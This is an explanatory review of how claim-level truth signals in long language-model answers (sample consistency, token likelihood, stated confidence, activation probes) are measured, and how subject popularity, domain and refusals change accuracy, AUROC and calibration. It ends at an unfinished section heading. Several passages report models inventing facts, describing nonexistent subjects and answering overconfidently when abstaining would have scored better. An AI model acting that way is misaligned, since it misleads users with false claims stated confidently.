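# How entity popularity and subject domain change which signals separate true from false claims in long model answers

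## Claims, truth signals and how they are measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its longer answers usually mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) broke biographies written by ChatGPT into single facts and found that 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. One verdict on a whole answer therefore tells a reader little, so much research now scores long answers claim by claim. A claim is a single statement from the answer that can be checked as true or false on its own. A truth signal is any number, computed for a claim, that should be higher when the claim is true. Once a signal has been developed, people can use it without looking anything up.

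Researchers usually test these signals on biographies of people with a Wikipedia page, but users also ask about minor painters, nerves of the forearm and laws of physics. On these other topics, answers may contain more errors, and a signal may also get worse at separating true claims from false ones. A study that measures only one of these effects can easily mistake it for the other. Signals may also degrade at different rates, so the best signal for film stars may not be the best for minor painters.

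### Four ways to score a birth year

Marta Hollesen is an invented person. Given the FActScore prompt "Tell me a bio of Marta Hollesen," a model might answer that she was a Danish botanical illustrator, born in 1871, who studied painting in Copenhagen. That answer makes five claims: she was Danish, she was a botanical illustrator, she was born in 1871, she studied painting, and she studied in Copenhagen. The discussion below follows the birth year claim, and all scores for her are made up.

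A **consistency signal** comes from asking again. Run the same prompt ten more times with random sampling on, and count the new answers that support the claim:

consistency = supporting samples / all samples

If three biographies give 1871, five give some other year and two give none, the score is 3/10 = 0.30. A variant leaves out the samples that are silent on the claim:

consistency without silence = supporting / (supporting + conflicting)

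In this example, the second formula gives 3/8, or 0.38, so the choice of formula makes little difference. But if two samples give 1871 and the other eight never mention a birth year, the first formula gives 0.2 and the second gives 1.0. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares the two formulas on three small models and three sets of prompts. The second formula, which leaves out silent samples, was worse at separating true from false claims in every comparison, usually by a wide margin.

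Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, used a graded form of the same idea. They used a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, but dropped the neutral class, reasoning that neutral sentences do not generally affect factuality. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared that choice with the plain probability of entailment, which performed better in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Facts that most samples leave out therefore seem less likely to be true, on average.

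A **likelihood signal** needs only the original answer and the probabilities behind it. The simplest version averages the log-probabilities of the *n* words or tokens that express the claim:

average log-probability = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

If the model gave "born" a probability of 0.6, "in" 0.9 and "1871" 0.2, the average natural logarithm of these probabilities is −0.74, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.48 per word. But a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, "1871" might have a low probability because the model could have named a town after "born in" instead of a year.

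Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, separated three kinds of hesitation: over which claim to make next, over how to word it, and over what the fact is. Only the last one bears on truth. Their claim-conditioned probability tries to isolate it. For each word, an inference model compares the text as written with versions that swap in the likeliest alternatives, up to ten of them:

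word score = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting meaning)]

The calculation ignores neutral alternatives, gives function words a score of 1, and multiplies the word scores to get the claim's score. Fadeeva and colleagues subtract this product from 1 to get an uncertainty, but here a higher score means less uncertainty. Suppose "1871" has probability 0.20, rival years together have 0.30, and the rest goes to place names, which are neutral. The year then scores 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. If "born" has no contradicting alternative, it scores 1, so the claim also scores 0.40.

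*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a fact, such as whether a price is $1,699 or $1,499, from uncertainty about phrasing, such as whether to write "an" or "the". Across 16 models and four languages, claim-conditioned probability was still the best overall of the likelihood-type scores the paper compared. The paper's own faster method came second overall but outperformed it among the most suspicious claims.

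**Stated confidence** comes from asking the model about the claim. One method asks for a rating from 0 to 10 and divides it by 10. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other method, P(True), which shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True".

P(True) = P(first token of the reply = "True")

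For Hollesen's birth year, this score might be 0.62. Kadavath and colleagues warned that the models tended to find their own samples plausible, and found that self-evaluation improved when they showed the model several other samples alongside the one being judged. For long answers, the question can include the claim alone or with the passage it came from, and the two versions give different scores.

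A **probe** is a small classifier that someone trains on the model's internal activations, using claims already labelled true or false. The plainest probe is logistic. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, took the hidden state *h* of each token, a long vector of numbers from a layer near the model's output, and computed

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

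Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and *p* estimates the chance that the token belongs to a fabricated name, date or other entity. The entity's score is the highest *p* among its tokens, because an error is often in only one part of the entity. If "1871" splits into the tokens "18" and "71", and the sums inside σ are −0.8 and 1.1, the token scores are 0.31 and 0.75. The entity's score is then 0.75, and its truth signal is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

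*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) applies a logistic formula of this kind once per answer, to a single hidden state taken before or after the model has written it. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network mainly on attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They avoided hidden states because those encode a lot of information about the subject matter, which makes overfitting more likely. Unlike the other signals, probes carry this risk because their weights are learned from examples on particular subjects, and users may ask about different ones.

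### How a claim gets its label

Judging whether 0.30 or 0.62 was the better score for the birth year requires knowing when Hollesen was born. Most work on long answers checks such claims with the FActScore procedure or a method derived from it.

Min and colleagues selected 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They gave the biography prompt to InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, and excluded refusals. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a machine-generated draft. A second group marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. A model's FActScore is the share of its facts that are supported, averaged over the prompts it answered. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

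*OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the three underlying assumptions: whether a fact is supported is not open to debate, every fact is equally important, and the reference does not contradict itself. Biographies satisfy these assumptions fairly well, but many other topics people ask about do not.

Hand-labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to check each fact against them. Its error rate of under 2% is the gap between the estimated and human averages for a whole system, so facts wrongly passed and facts wrongly failed cancel out. Fadeeva and colleagues checked 100 single claims by hand and found that the automatic label was right for 77.2% of them. Tests of truth signals rely on single labels, so the 77.2% figure is the relevant one, though it comes from a small sample.

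"Not supported" is also harder to interpret for obscure subjects, because it covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. An award missing from a long article on a famous actor is probably fictitious, but if a four-sentence page on Marta Hollesen omits where she studied, that is only weak evidence against a claim about her education. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT facts about rare or very rare people and found that three were true, including the title of a published memoir. With a sample of 30, the share of such facts that are true could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

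The labeling error also runs in one direction, marking true claims as false. A signal that correctly scored those claims high is then penalized, so some of the apparent loss of quality on little-known people could come from the labels.

Web search provides more reference material but doesn't remove the bias. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search for each entity and return "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and counted the last two as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the team planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the pipeline caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities. "Insufficient information" should be a more common verdict where the web has little on a subject, and that verdict counts against the claim.

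### Ranking and calibration

Suppose Hollesen's page is good enough to label all five claims, and that resampling gave these consistency scores:

| Claim | Consistency | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was Danish | 0.9 | true |
| She was a botanical illustrator | 0.8 | true |
| She studied painting | 0.6 | false |
| She studied in Copenhagen | 0.4 | false |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.3 | true |

AUROC is the chance that a random true claim scores above a random false one. Suppose an answer about a person contains three true claims, giving her nationality, profession and birth year, and two false ones. That makes six pairs of one true and one false claim. If the nationality and profession each score above both false claims and the birth year scores above neither, the true claim scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives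 1.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how free a list of flagged claims is from false alarms. Researchers in this field often treat false claims as the ones to find. Claims are flagged from the lowest score upwards. The birth year comes first and is a false alarm. Copenhagen comes next, so one of the two flagged claims is false, a precision of 1/2. Painting follows, with precision 2/3. The average of those two values, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.58. Random flagging would get about 0.40, the share of claims that are false.

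If we add two more copies of each true claim with the same scores, AUROC stays at 0.67 because the share of correctly ranked pairs is unchanged. The precisions fall to 1/4 and 2/5, so PR-AUC drops to 0.33 even though the signal is the same. In the tests by Shelmanov and colleagues, the random baseline for PR-AUC was 0.29 for biographies and 0.10 for films, so a PR-AUC of 0.29 is no better than chance for biographies but nearly three times chance for films. AUROC is safer to compare across subjects, but it can also mislead when well-known and obscure people are pooled into one figure.

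Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely scores match the share of claims that are true. It is calculated by grouping claims with similar scores, finding the gap between each group's average score and the share of its claims that are true, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if five claims score 0.9 and three are true, the gap is 0.3. If five more score 0.5 and two are true, the gap is 0.1, and the ECE across both groups is 0.2. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size, and other groupings give somewhat different values.

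A signal can have a good AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. Halving every score in the table leaves AUROC unchanged, even though each score now represents a different probability that the claim is true. Giving every claim the same score, equal to the overall share of true claims, makes ECE zero but AUROC only 0.5. Real signals can also rank differently on the two measures. For Llama 3 8B on LongFact, a set of prompts across 38 topics, *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that the 0–10 rating had a lower calibration error than consistency (3.5% against 8.5%), but consistency had the better AUROC (0.77 against 0.67).

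Bouchard and colleagues found a more extreme case in PageRank, a consistency score computed from the network of claims and the sampled answers that entail them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's science and geography answers, it ranked claims better than any other score they tried, yet its calibration error was above 0.6 throughout. Good ranking is enough for deleting the least reliable tenth of an answer, but printing "80% likely" beside a claim requires calibration.

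### Popularity, subject and task

No one can directly observe a model's exposure to a person during training, so researchers use proxies. One is page views of the person's Wikipedia article. Another is the number of facts about the person in a database such as Wikidata. A third is how often the person is mentioned in the training text or in a substitute for it, such as Wikipedia.

Measures of popularity can disagree. A politician in last month's scandal has many page views but perhaps few mentions in older text. A medieval bishop may appear in dozens of articles that hardly anyone opens, and a lower-league footballer can have a long list of recorded clubs and little else. Min and colleagues found that mismatched page titles and failures to link a name to the right person made some people look rarer than they were, so they used the larger of page views and Wikipedia mentions. They sorted people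 into five bands, from under 100 ("very rare") to 100,000 and above ("very frequent"). Studies that use such bands mostly find that accuracy falls with rarity.

Refusals complicate the popularity bands, since ChatGPT declined to answer for 14% of the people in the FActScore sample. If it declined mainly for obscure people, the rarest band contains only the obscure people it did write about.

Comparisons between subjects can also reflect differences in popularity. For their science and geography set, Bouchard and colleagues chose the 100 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains with the longest Wikipedia articles. Fadeeva and colleagues tested on people whom GPT-4 listed as the most famous since 1900. A gap between FActScore's biographies, which include very rare entities, and a set of well-documented mountains may reflect the subject, the popularity of the items, or both.

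Domain shift can be a change of subject or a change of task. After a change of subject, the model still recalls facts and states them in prose, but about chemistry instead of people, for example. A change of task might require it to solve arithmetic problems instead of recalling facts. Kadavath and colleagues tested a change of task by training a classifier on trivia to predict which questions a model would get right, then applying it to arithmetic, story completion and code. The classifier could still partly distinguish questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but it was poorly calibrated.

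Studies of activations suggest why a probe might struggle on a new task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions inside the model. However, a change of task is not always easy to distinguish from a change of subject. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds similarly weak overlap between ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA and treats them as three tasks, but the first two are both sets of multiple-choice science questions, so the difference between them could equally count as a change of subject.

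## What arithmetic and theory predict

Suppose a test set has 100 claims about famous people, 90 of them true, and 100 claims about obscure people, 40 of them true. A score that depends only on popularity gives 1 to every claim in the first group and 0 to every claim in the second. Within each group, all scores are equal, so the score can't rank a true claim above a false one, and its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the groups raises its AUROC to 0.77.

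### Pooled and within-group AUROC

The pool contains 130 true claims and 70 false ones, which makes 130 × 70 = 9,100 true-false pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs that the score ranks correctly, with ties counted as half.

| True claim about | False claim about | Pairs | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| famous person | obscure person | 90 × 60 = 5,400 | 1 | 5,400 |
| famous person | famous person | 90 × 10 = 900 | ½ | 450 |
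| obscure person | obscure person | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | ½ | 1,200 |
| obscure person | famous person | 40 × 10 = 400 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 7,050, and 7,050/9,100 = 0.77. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives the same calculation for any number of groups. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

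Here λ is the share of pairs in which both claims come from the same group. In the example, λ is 3,300/9,100, or 0.36. The within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the between-group AUROC is 5,400/5,800, or 0.93, so the whole advantage over guessing comes from pairs whose claims come from different groups.

A signal that ranks a true claim above a false one 70% of the time, whichever groups they come from, has an AUROC of 0.70 both within each group and in the pool. On pooled data, it therefore scores lower than popularity. Someone screening thousands of biographies for the least reliable ones could reasonably use popularity. But popularity doesn't help a reader decide which claim about Marta Hollesen to check, because all five claims are about the same person and so have the same popularity score.

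Pooling can also make a signal look worse. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated two datasets, each with an AUROC of 0.7. When the second dataset had more positive cases and higher scores, the combined AUROC rose to 0.85. When it had higher scores but fewer positive cases, the combined AUROC fell below 0.7. A signal that gave its highest scores to claims about obscure people would look worse for the same reason.

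A score can separate true from false claims perfectly within every group and still do badly when the groups are pooled. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct such a score by placing every claim in one group above every claim in the next. With three groups of equal size, each half true, its pooled AUROC is only 0.67. They also reanalysed 11,019 answers from one language model across four question-answering tasks, comparing 35 uncertainty scores pair by pair. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one score won on all four tasks but lost under some mixture of them. They deliberately searched for mixtures that caused reversals, so 66 is not an estimate of how often ordinary benchmarks mislead.

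Converting scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals, though Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that this can discard useful information about which groups are riskier. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) takes a simpler approach, reporting pooled AUROC for completeness but not as a main result.

### Accuracy and calibration error

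Calibration error depends more directly on accuracy. Suppose a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.9. If 90% of its claims about famous people are true, the calibration error for that group is |0.9 − 0.9| = 0. If 40% of its claims about obscure people are true, the error is |0.9 − 0.4| = 0.5. The signal is identical in both groups, and its AUROC is 0.5 in each.

Over all 200 claims, 65% are true, so the overall error is 0.25. Lowering the constant to 0.65 brings the overall error to zero but leaves an error of 0.25 in each group: the confidence is now too low for famous people and too high for obscure ones. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, therefore define the bias of a score separately for each group *g* and score level *p*:

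bias(*p*, *g*) = average of (*Y* − *p*) over the claims in *g* that score *p*

*Y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Unlike calibration within groups, calibration over the whole dataset allows a positive bias for national leaders to cancel a negative bias for local politicians.

Even if a signal separates true from false claims equally well for famous and obscure people, the same score can mean a different chance of truth in each group. Suppose a high score is three times as common among true claims as among false ones in both groups. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a claim is true are 9 to 1 for famous people and 2 to 3 for obscure people. A high score triples those odds to 27 to 1 and 2 to 1, or a 96% chance of truth for famous people and 67% for obscure people. A rise in calibration error on obscure subjects is therefore not evidence that the signal has become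 worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### Errors on facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some errors on rare facts follow from statistics alone, whatever the model's architecture and even if its training text contains no mistakes. Their simplest result makes five assumptions:

- Training documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and each contains at most one fact.
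- Every statement in the training documents is true.
- The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone work them out. What a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, but 572 < 120,523 is not.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training documents, all statements missing from them are equally likely to be true, and equally likely to turn up in future text.

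The central quantity is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents *n*. By a classical result of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, this rate estimates how much of any further text would state facts not yet seen. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

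where true statements number at most e^(−*s*) times the false ones. "Miscalibration" here compares how often the model generates statements with how often they occur in the source text, so it is different from the ECE of a truth signal.

For example, if 200,000 of a million documents each contain a fact found nowhere else, the monofact rate is 0.20. With miscalibration of 0.03, a million falsehoods for every fact, and δ = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.006, and at least 16% of the statements the model generates are false.

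If 20% of new text would state facts absent from the training data, a calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Among these, false statements far outnumber true ones, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They treat generation as at least as hard as judging whether a given answer is valid, and show that

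error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (small terms)

The misclassification rate comes from using the model's own probabilities to sort valid answers from random errors. For arbitrary facts this leads to a bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, only once:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − miscalibration

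*E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005, as is the third term with a billion training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a well-calibrated model should therefore get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong before any further training. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so a much stronger bound of this kind is impossible.

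Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts and varying how often the facts repeated. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. They then fine-tuned four small transformer models on synthetic biographies, and lower monofact rates again went with fewer hallucinations. For one of these models, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training worsened calibration but cut hallucinations by about 40%.

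Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, obtain similar bounds from a simpler quantity, the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. Under the same assumptions about facts, any model that often produces such statements will usually hallucinate, calibrated or not.

Kalai and Vempala's separate bound for each type of fact is the most useful extension for comparing subjects. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound for them is close to zero, while the bound for birth dates of private citizens may be high. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also attributes hallucinations under this theory to the long tail of the training distribution. A change of subject could therefore change accuracy by changing the share of facts seen once. But models also invent references to books and articles, most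 of which should appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause of these errors.

### What the bound leaves open about detection

The theory limits how often errors occur, but not how well a signal can find them. Kalai and Vempala consider their result consistent with evidence that a model's probabilities, activations or answers to follow-up questions can reveal its hallucinations. A model trained to predict text has to produce plausible sentences about things like what a stranger ate for lunch, even if its internal states distinguish those sentences from facts it has learned. Kalai and colleagues' framework also gives no information about which claim in a long answer is false, because it counts a whole biography as an error if it contains any falsehood.

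The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true does have a consequence for signals, though. A signal might separate recalled facts from guesses, but it couldn't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Suppose a signal gives every recalled fact a 1 and every guess a 0, all recalled facts are true, and one guess in six is right. The accuracies from the earlier example then imply these numbers:

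| Group | Recalled | Lucky guesses | Wrong guesses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 88 | 2 | 10 | (88 + 2 × ½)/90 = 0.99 |
| Obscure | 28 | 12 | 60 | (28 + 12 × ½)/40 = 0.85 |

Every recalled fact scores higher than every wrong guess, and every lucky guess ties with every wrong one. The signal detects guessing perfectly in both groups, but its AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.85 because more of the true claims about obscure people are lucky guesses. So a fall in within-group AUROC may not be independent of the fall in accuracy. A change in the share of true claims leaves AUROC unaffected only if the score distributions for true claims and for false claims both stay the same.

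Real guesses also vary in how likely they are to be right. A Danish surname makes "Danish" a much better guess than any particular birth year, so a signal could gain some AUROC on obscure people just by scoring claims about nationality above claims about dates.

### Predicted failures of the four signals

The predictions below follow from how each signal works. They are hypotheses to be tested, not findings.

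**Consistency** should catch false guesses that vary between samples, but not those the model repeats. If a model has no information about Hollesen beyond her name and spreads its guesses evenly over 40 plausible birth years, there is a (39/40)^10, or 78%, chance that none of ten new samples repeats the original year and the claim scores zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

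But if the same model calls women artists of that period "painters" 70% of the time, the claim that she was a painter will score about 0.7 whether or not it is true. Consistency should therefore work well on obscure subjects when the errors are mostly dates, numbers and titles, and less well when they are professions or nationalities. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) draws a related distinction between random guesses, which change with the wording of the prompt, and persistent errors.

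A test on short factual questions suggests that errors that repeat and errors that change between answers are both common. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had each of four models answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. Their scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions, so it may have withheld many of its less stable guesses. The test did not sort questions by popularity, so it can't show whether repeated errors are more common for obscure subjects.

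**Likelihood** should mix the rarity of a name with doubt about the fact. The log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and for a name that sum has two parts:

log P(name) = log P(which person) + log P(spelling, given the person)

Suppose a model names Hollesen's teacher and is equally uncertain about the person whether the teacher is famous or obscure, giving the first token of the name a probability of 0.8 in both cases. The famous name needs one more token, at 0.99. The obscure name needs three more, at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, because its spelling is harder to predict. The geometric mean probability per token is 0.89 for the famous name and 0.74 for the obscure one, despite the equal uncertainty about the person. This difference could help separate true from false claims in pooled data, where rare names often go with false claims, but it adds noise among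 claims about equally obscure people.

Claim-conditioned probability should be less affected, since it is designed to exclude uncertainty about wording. It would still give "painter" a high score, because the model puts little probability on other professions. Token likelihood and consistency across samples both reflect the same distribution over possible answers, so they should tend to miss the same stereotyped guesses.

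**Stated confidence** may stay nearly flat as accuracy falls. Its calibration error would then grow by about as much as accuracy dropped, as in the example with a constant 0.9. One reason to expect this is that post-training can damage calibration. In OpenAI's results, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The four models in the two-answer test were also overconfident. They were told that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so they should have answered only when more than 75% sure. Without the consistency check, all four scored worse on average than if they had always abstained.

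Overconfidence doesn't prove that confidence is flat. A model might lower its confidence by the same amount for every claim about an unfamiliar person, which would improve calibration and pooled AUROC but leave the ranking of claims within each biography unchanged.

A probe may learn cues about a claim's subject instead of its truth. In the 200-claim example, calling every claim about a famous person true and every claim about an obscure person false gives 150 correct labels, or 75%, compared with 65% for calling everything true. Training therefore rewards a probe for detecting fame. A probe that detects only fame could reach an AUROC of 0.77 on a mixed test set, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 on a test set of only obscure people. On chemistry questions, the features it used to detect famous people might be uninformative.

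A probe that had instead learned to distinguish recall from guessing should keep more of its accuracy on new subjects. To tell the two kinds of probe apart, researchers would need to test them within narrow bands of popularity and compare them with a classifier that uses only the subject's popularity.

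## Studies that sort claims by how well known the subject is

The most direct way to test these predictions is to sort subjects by popularity and compare the groups. This comparison can produce three findings, which papers often fail to distinguish. Claims about obscure subjects may be true less often, a signal may give them lower confidence scores on average, or the signal may be worse at ranking the true ones above the false ones. As the earlier examples showed, lower accuracy or lower average confidence doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse.

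### Accuracy

In 2023, Min and colleagues had human annotators check ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia. The annotators judged that Wikipedia supported 80% of the facts about the best-known people and 16% of those about the least-known. PerplexityAI, which uses search, also did worse on lesser-known people, so access to documents did not remove the effect.

In *LUQ*, Zhang and colleagues gave biography prompts to six models and sorted the results into FActScore's five popularity bands. Answers about better-known people were generally more factual, except that GPT-4's accuracy was fairly steady across the bands. GPT-4 also declined to write about many of the lesser-known people, though.

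Those models are now old, and the pattern in newer ones is less uniform. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout to list everything they could about a subject in short statements such as "Hollesen, birth year, 1871". They measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about the subject and drew 200 subjects from each of three popularity groups. Another language model checked a sample of 1,000 statements per group against Wikipedia and other web pages. In the table, precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model produced.

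| Model | Measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

Only DeepSeek was clearly less accurate on less popular subjects, with a gap of about 12 points between the most and least popular groups. With 1,000 statements per group, sampling error could produce a gap of around four points, so the differences of three or four points for GPT-5.4 and Llama may be noise. On less popular subjects, GPT-5.4 mainly had lower recall, meaning it left out more of what the sources contained, but it did not make many more unsupported statements.

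The steep decline of 2023 may persist despite this result. Giordano and Razniewski kept only subjects with at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, and they used a language model to screen out subjects it rated uninformative. Many of FActScore's "very rare" people would probably fail those tests. Their prompt also warned models that a less popular subject might have only five or ten known facts, and instructed them to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. A model that follows those instructions can keep its accuracy steady by writing less.

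The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers gave the checker reference facts as if a model had written them, it confirmed 91% of those from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from other web pages. If obscure subjects depend more on those other pages, the checker's errors would make models look worse on obscure subjects. The flat result for GPT-5.4 is therefore a little more convincing than the decline for DeepSeek.

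The kind of subject made a larger difference to DeepSeek than popularity did. In a separate run with 100 subjects of each of ten kinds, its precision was 66% for events and 35% for people. GPT-5.4's precision was between 82% and 92% for all ten kinds. People had the lowest combined score for precision and recall in all three models, which matters because so much research on truth signals uses biographies. But Giordano and Razniewski did not match the ten samples for popularity, so some of DeepSeek's 31-point gap could come from sampling obscure people and famous events.

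### Refusals

GPT-4's accuracy in the *LUQ* experiment may have stayed steady because the model refused many prompts about lesser-known people. It answered every prompt in the three most popular bands, but refused about 25% in the "rare" band and 30% in the "very rare" band, so its accuracy in those two bands covers only the people it wrote about.

Refusals can have a large effect on a comparison. Suppose a model would get 60% of its claims right for 70 obscure people and 20% right for another 30, with the same number of claims about each person. If it answers every prompt, its accuracy for the group is 48%. If it refuses to answer about those 30, its accuracy is 60%, even though its claims about the other 70 are no more accurate than before.

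Refusals can also change how good a truth signal looks. Biographies that a model makes up entirely should vary a lot from sample to sample, so a consistency signal can easily catch their errors. If the model refuses those prompts, the remaining errors are harder to catch, and the signal's measured quality may fall even though the signal hasn't changed. Results for GPT-4 fit this account. Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation between each answer's uncertainty and its factuality, where −1 would be ideal. The correlation was weakest for GPT-4, at −0.60, and ranged from −0.71 to −0.85 for the other five models. They attribute the difference to GPT-4's refusals, which left few answers with high uncertainty.

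Newer models differ widely in when they decline to answer. Giordano and Razniewski asked models about 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek averaged about 45 statements for each subject it described, compared with about ten for GPT-5.4 and seven for Llama, so counting refusals alone would miss much of the difference in how much the models make up.

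A model may also return an empty answer for reasons other than ignorance. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 real people, but for no more than 16 subjects of any other kind, and the researchers suspect that safety training makes it less likely to answer questions about individuals. Reasoning effort also affects how often a model answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave empty answers for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort, while its precision fell from 85% to 77%. Two tests of the same model can therefore cover different sets of obscure subjects if they use different effort settings.

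### Average confidence

In *LUQ*, average uncertainty rose as people became rarer, meaning that the models' repeated answers agreed less when they wrote about less familiar people.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, a project by a different team, give figures for the same effect. They had the model Qwen3-14B write biographies of 2,000 people, then sampled 20 more answers to each prompt. A language model judged whether each new answer supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim in the original. The disagreement score for a claim is

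disagreement = contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)

Disagreement is 1 minus the consistency score that leaves out silent samples. In the training data, it averaged 0.16 for people whose Wikipedia pages had more than 100,000 views a month and 0.48 for people with fewer than 10,000. Average consistency was therefore 0.84 for the first group and 0.52 for the second.

The paper also reports that the model hallucinates about three times as often on the less popular people. This appears to be a difference in average confidence that the paper presents as one in accuracy, because it matches the ratio between the two disagreement scores and nobody checked these training claims against an outside source. Given the other evidence on biographies, accuracy probably does fall along with confidence here, but it could fall by a quite different amount.

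A drop in average confidence is useful in practice. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the 15% of answers with the highest uncertainty, the average factuality of the remaining answers rose from 68.3% to 75.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 55.7% to 62.9% for Yi-34B-Chat. Some of the gain may come simply from withholding answers about obscure people, much as a score based only on popularity did well in the pooled AUROC example.

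Both results concern consistency. They leave open the prediction that stated confidence stays nearly flat as accuracy falls.

### Ranking within popularity bands

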